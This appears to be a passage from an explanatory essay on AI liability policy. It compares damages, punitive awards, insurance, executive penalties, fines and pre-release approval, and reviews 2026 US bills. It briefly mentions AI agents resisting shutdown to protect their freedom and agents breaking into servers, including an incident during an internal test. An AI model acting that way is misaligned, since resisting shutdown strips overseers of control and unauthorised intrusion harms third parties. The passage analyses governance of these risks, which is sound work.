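These calculations are about companies. An AI agent that breaks into a server owns nothing and has no reason to fear a penalty unless somebody trains it to. Kolt explains that the law usually steers people who act for others by appealing to their self-interest through bonuses, fines, lost licences or prison. An AI agent doesn't value money or freedom by default, so these incentives don't influence it.

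Developers could try to build agents that care about their own money or freedom, but Kolt warns that this might backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, the problem that agency law exists to solve. One that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Some researchers think such resistance could arise even if nobody designs it.

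Kolt also observes that agents often do harm through incompetence. A customer service agent that invents a refund policy isn't being disloyal, and the threat of punishment wouldn't teach it the real policy.

A fine can work only by changing what people do, such as how they train the agent, which tools they give it and how closely they watch it. It can't change how a reckless agent acts in the middle of a task. If the developer knows how to prevent the harm, a fine gives them a reason to do so. If the developer doesn't know how, a large enough fine may persuade them to keep the agent off the market, which is also useful.

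### Charging more for smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked such a disaster, so that developers pay for the risk before any disaster happens.

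Suppose the €300 million company's carelessness also creates a 1-in-20 risk of a €20 million accident, such as an agent disabling a hospital's computers, and the same €2 million precaution would prevent both accidents. Under ordinary damages, the company expects to lose €1 million from the smaller accident and €0.3 million from the larger one. The total of €1.3 million is less than the precaution costs, so the company still doesn't take it.

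The company would never pay for €9.7 million of the expected harm. To charge the company for it when the small accident happens, a court would divide that amount by the accident's 1-in-20 chance and award €194 million in punitive damages. The company would then expect to pay 0.05 × (€20 million + €194 million) + €0.3 million = €11 million, which equals the total expected harm, so it would buy the precaution.

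A much smaller award might be enough. If the law limited punitive damages to three times the ordinary damages, as three attorneys general requested in the Tesla case, the company would still expect to pay €4.3 million. But the method works only if small accidents are fairly common. If their probability were 1 in 200, even an award that took everything the company owned would raise its expected loss to only €1.8 million, so it would skip the precaution.

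The company might also find a way to prevent only the small accidents. A €500,000 filter that protected hospitals but left the larger risk unchanged would bring its total expected cost to €0.8 million, including its €0.3 million expected loss from the catastrophe. The small accidents would no longer warn society of the larger risk, which would remain. Weil concedes that liability could have this effect, and proposes allowing punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest further protection against the small harm would also reduce the large risk. Courts would then reward such filters less, but where a filter is the cheapest protection, the developer would have no new reason to address the risk of catastrophe.

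Courts would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. If one expert says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 100,000, the award would be either €194 million or €1.9 million, depending on which estimate the court accepts. Judges have little basis for choosing between them.

American law would have to change first. It generally requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for strict liability, under which developers would pay for harm even if they had been careful, as people who use dynamite or keep a tiger do.

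Researchers disagree about how large a role such liability should play. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung regard it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives, while Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants it to be central. On the numbers above, Weil's proposal works well for dangers that produce frequent small accidents with the same cause, but the other three have the stronger argument when a danger gives no warning.

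### Insurance and proof of funds

A law could instead require the company to insure itself for the full €10 billion. A fair premium would be €10 million without the precaution and close to nothing with it, so the company would spend the €2 million on the precaution. It wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, since 97% of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay.

Compulsory insurance makes a company more careful only if the insurer can see whether the company took the precaution. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured company loses even the €0.3 million incentive to be careful that it had without insurance. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion.

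An insurer could set the premium for the loan system by rerunning a sample of applications. For a frontier model, it would have to judge whether the developer's safeguards would hold in a situation that nobody has seen. Fire insurers learned the value of sprinklers from many thousands of fires, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

Insurers' behaviour in 2025 and 2026 suggests that they doubt they could cover AI failures that harm many customers at once. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the amount was much lower. The next month, it reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. An executive at the broker Aon told the paper that insurers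 could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one developer's mistake.

In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By October, the chief executive of the broker Marsh was warning that AI exclusions could create uncertainty, according to Insurance Journal. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London, however, began covering losses from faulty chatbots in 2025 through a start-up called Armilla. The same year, another start-up, AIUC, began combining insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard.

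An insurance market exists for ordinary failures, and it may well make vendors more careful. But $300 million is about 3% of the cover the company in the example would need. A law that demanded the full amount today might amount to a ban, because nobody would sell the policy. Weil's more recent proposal, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities and reserve punitive damages for harms that insurers won't cover.

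Requiring companies to prove they hold enough assets avoids relying on an insurer, but it shuts out smaller companies. If the law required €2 billion in assets, the €300 million company couldn't operate, even though it could pay for the precaution 150 times over, and frontier AI would be left to a few very large firms. It seems better to make a parent company liable for its subsidiary, because otherwise a rich developer could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Shavell notes that extending liability to another party reduces risk to the degree that this party has assets at stake and can control the injurer.

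### Penalties for executives

Making executives pay personally for a catastrophe adds little deterrence. If the chief executive owns €20 million, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing all of it is an expected loss of €20,000. Prison can still deter someone who can't afford a fine, because they can fear losing years of freedom. Shavell includes criminal liability among the remedies for this reason, but adds that it is expensive for society to impose.

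Criminal liability for executives is hard to use. Since 2016, senior bank managers in the UK have faced up to seven years in prison for a reckless decision that causes their bank to fail. By 2025, prosecutors had not convicted anyone under that law. After a failure, it is difficult to show that one person made the decision and knew the risk. Executives who fear prison may also prefer that nobody writes the risk down, which would deprive auditors of the documents they need most.

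Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents to face criminal and civil liability for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Supporters argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. But criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, and agents sometimes do things that nobody at the company intended or foresaw. A narrower offence would be easier to prove. If the law required a named executive to sign a statement that the company ran a certain test, a prosecutor would need to show only that the test didn't take place and that the executive knew.

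### Fining the risk before the harm

The authority can fine a company for skipping a precaution without waiting for the accident, just as it can fine the loan vendor for skipping tests. Suppose the law sets a €15 million fine, which the company can pay, for skipping the €2 million precaution. If the authority checks 14% of companies, skipping the precaution costs €2.1 million on average, which is more than taking it, so the company complies. The size of the catastrophe no longer matters, because the fine depends on conduct that an inspector can observe.

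Shavell found a similar advantage in the negligence rule. Suppose a precaution costs €200,000 and halves a company's risk. Under strict liability, it saves the company €150,000 of a €300,000 expected loss, so it isn't worth buying. Under the negligence rule, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing, so it saves the full €300,000 and the precaution is worth buying.

Fining companies for skipping a precaution is the most promising remedy where the right precaution is known, such as secure storage for model weights, tests for known dangers or honest incident reports. The fine still has to exceed the cost of the precaution. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that a June 2026 draft of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, set a penalty of only $1 million per violation.

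A company that follows every rule pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may still build something that shouldn't be built. An authority also can't write a rule about a danger it doesn't understand.

### Approval before release

Where fines cannot be made to deter a harm, a regulator can instead require the company to show that its model is safe enough before anyone uses it. This requirement applies before an irreversible harm occurs, and it works even if the company has too little money to pay a large fine. Competitors in the regulator's jurisdiction must also wait for approval, so companies have less reason to race.

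The authority still needs sanctions against companies that release a model without permission. But unlike a skipped test, which may stay hidden for years, an unapproved release by a known company is easy to see, and the authority can order the company to stop before it gains much.

A coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate in September 2026 to ask for binding government standards and independent evaluation before deployment. They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that companies choose what to disclose when transparency is voluntary. ARI (2026), one of the signatories, published the letter.

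The first argument against approval is its cost. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, and each review delays a product by two months, which costs €50 million. The reviews then cost €1 billion a year. If each model has a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing €10 billion in harm and the reviews catch half of the dangerous models, they prevent €100 million of expected harm a year (20 × €10 million × 0.5), a tenth of their cost. If the possible harm is €1 trillion, they prevent €10 billion. They break even when the possible harm is €100 billion. Much of the dispute about approval is over which of these figures is realistic.

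The assumption that a review catches half of the dangerous models may be too generous. Evaluators can test for a known ability, such as helping with a weapon, but have trouble ruling out behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions. A weak review could do harm if courts treated an approved company as blameless. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a release gate is only as effective as the agency's capacity allows, and calls for keeping liability for severe harm as a backstop. It adds that with about five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

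Approval before release also does not prevent harm done earlier, such as the break-in at Hugging Face during an internal test. A rule for such cases would have to cover internal use, which means putting officials or auditors inside the company while it develops a model.

### The proposals in Congress

American policy has moved back and forth on this question. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models around 2023, but that attention later shifted to published safety plans. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills had also moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The incidents of 2026 revived interest in both licensing and liability. In October, the Trump administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.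 In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expected this to lead to conflict over who pays.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main bills on 4 December, when none had become law. The table adds two narrower proposals, including a draft described in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

| Proposal | Main control | Likely weakness |
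|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Developers need approval before release; independent organisations do the testing | Depends on testers keeping up with every release |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent testing, and government power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators test models before internal or outside use; developers are liable for unintended actions against third parties | Most measures start only after 18 months |
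| Hawley–Murphy bill | Criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents | Acts after the break-in |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan draft) | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers | A developer may be unable to pay |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to matching each remedy to the harm it suits. It would use liability for accidents that a developer can pay for, civil penalties for breaking rules, and an emergency power to stop a model that poses an immediate danger. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which addresses the race directly. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but the rest would take 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait.

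According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Reserving the strongest power for the largest harms makes sense in principle, since fines can handle many smaller ones. But Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already is. Much would depend on how strong officials' evidence of the threat had to be before the model caused any harm.

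### Deciding whether fines are enough

A legislator or regulator could take a particular harm through these steps:

1. Estimate how much harm the system could do, how likely it is, and what the best precaution costs. Include the cost of falling behind a competitor. If experts disagree about the probability by a factor of 100, do the sums at both ends.
2. Find an operator that the authority can identify and reach. If the eventual user will be untraceable, look further up the chain, for instance to the developer before it publishes the model's weights.
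3. Work out the most that this operator could really lose, which is the smaller of its assets and the legal maximum. Multiply by the chance that it will have to pay, and reduce the result for delay.
4. If that exceeds the cost of the precaution, and society could recover from a first accident, rely on fines and damages.
5. If it doesn't, fine the missing precaution instead of the harm, and inspect often enough to make the fine count. Add compulsory insurance if insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones. Then repeat the sums.
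6. If the penalty is still too small, or a first accident would be one too many, require approval beforehand, provided that a test can detect the danger at a cost below the harm it prevents.
7. If no such test exists, decide openly whether to restrict the system until there is one or to accept the risk.

| Case | Expected penalty | Cost of complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan system, with a 5% detection probability and a €15 million fine | €750,000 | €300,000 | Fines are enough |
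| €300 million company, penalised only after a catastrophe | €0.3 million | €2 million | Fine the missing precaution and inspect at least 14% of companies |
| Developer in a race, certain to be fined | €600 million | €2 billion | Require approval from all competitors |
| Anonymous criminal using an open-weight model | Close to zero | Any amount | Check the model before the developer publishes it |

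The last row is the hardest to put into practice, because a developer in another country may publish a similar model without seeking approval. In that case, requiring approval at home gives governments and companies time to repair the software and systems such a model might attack.
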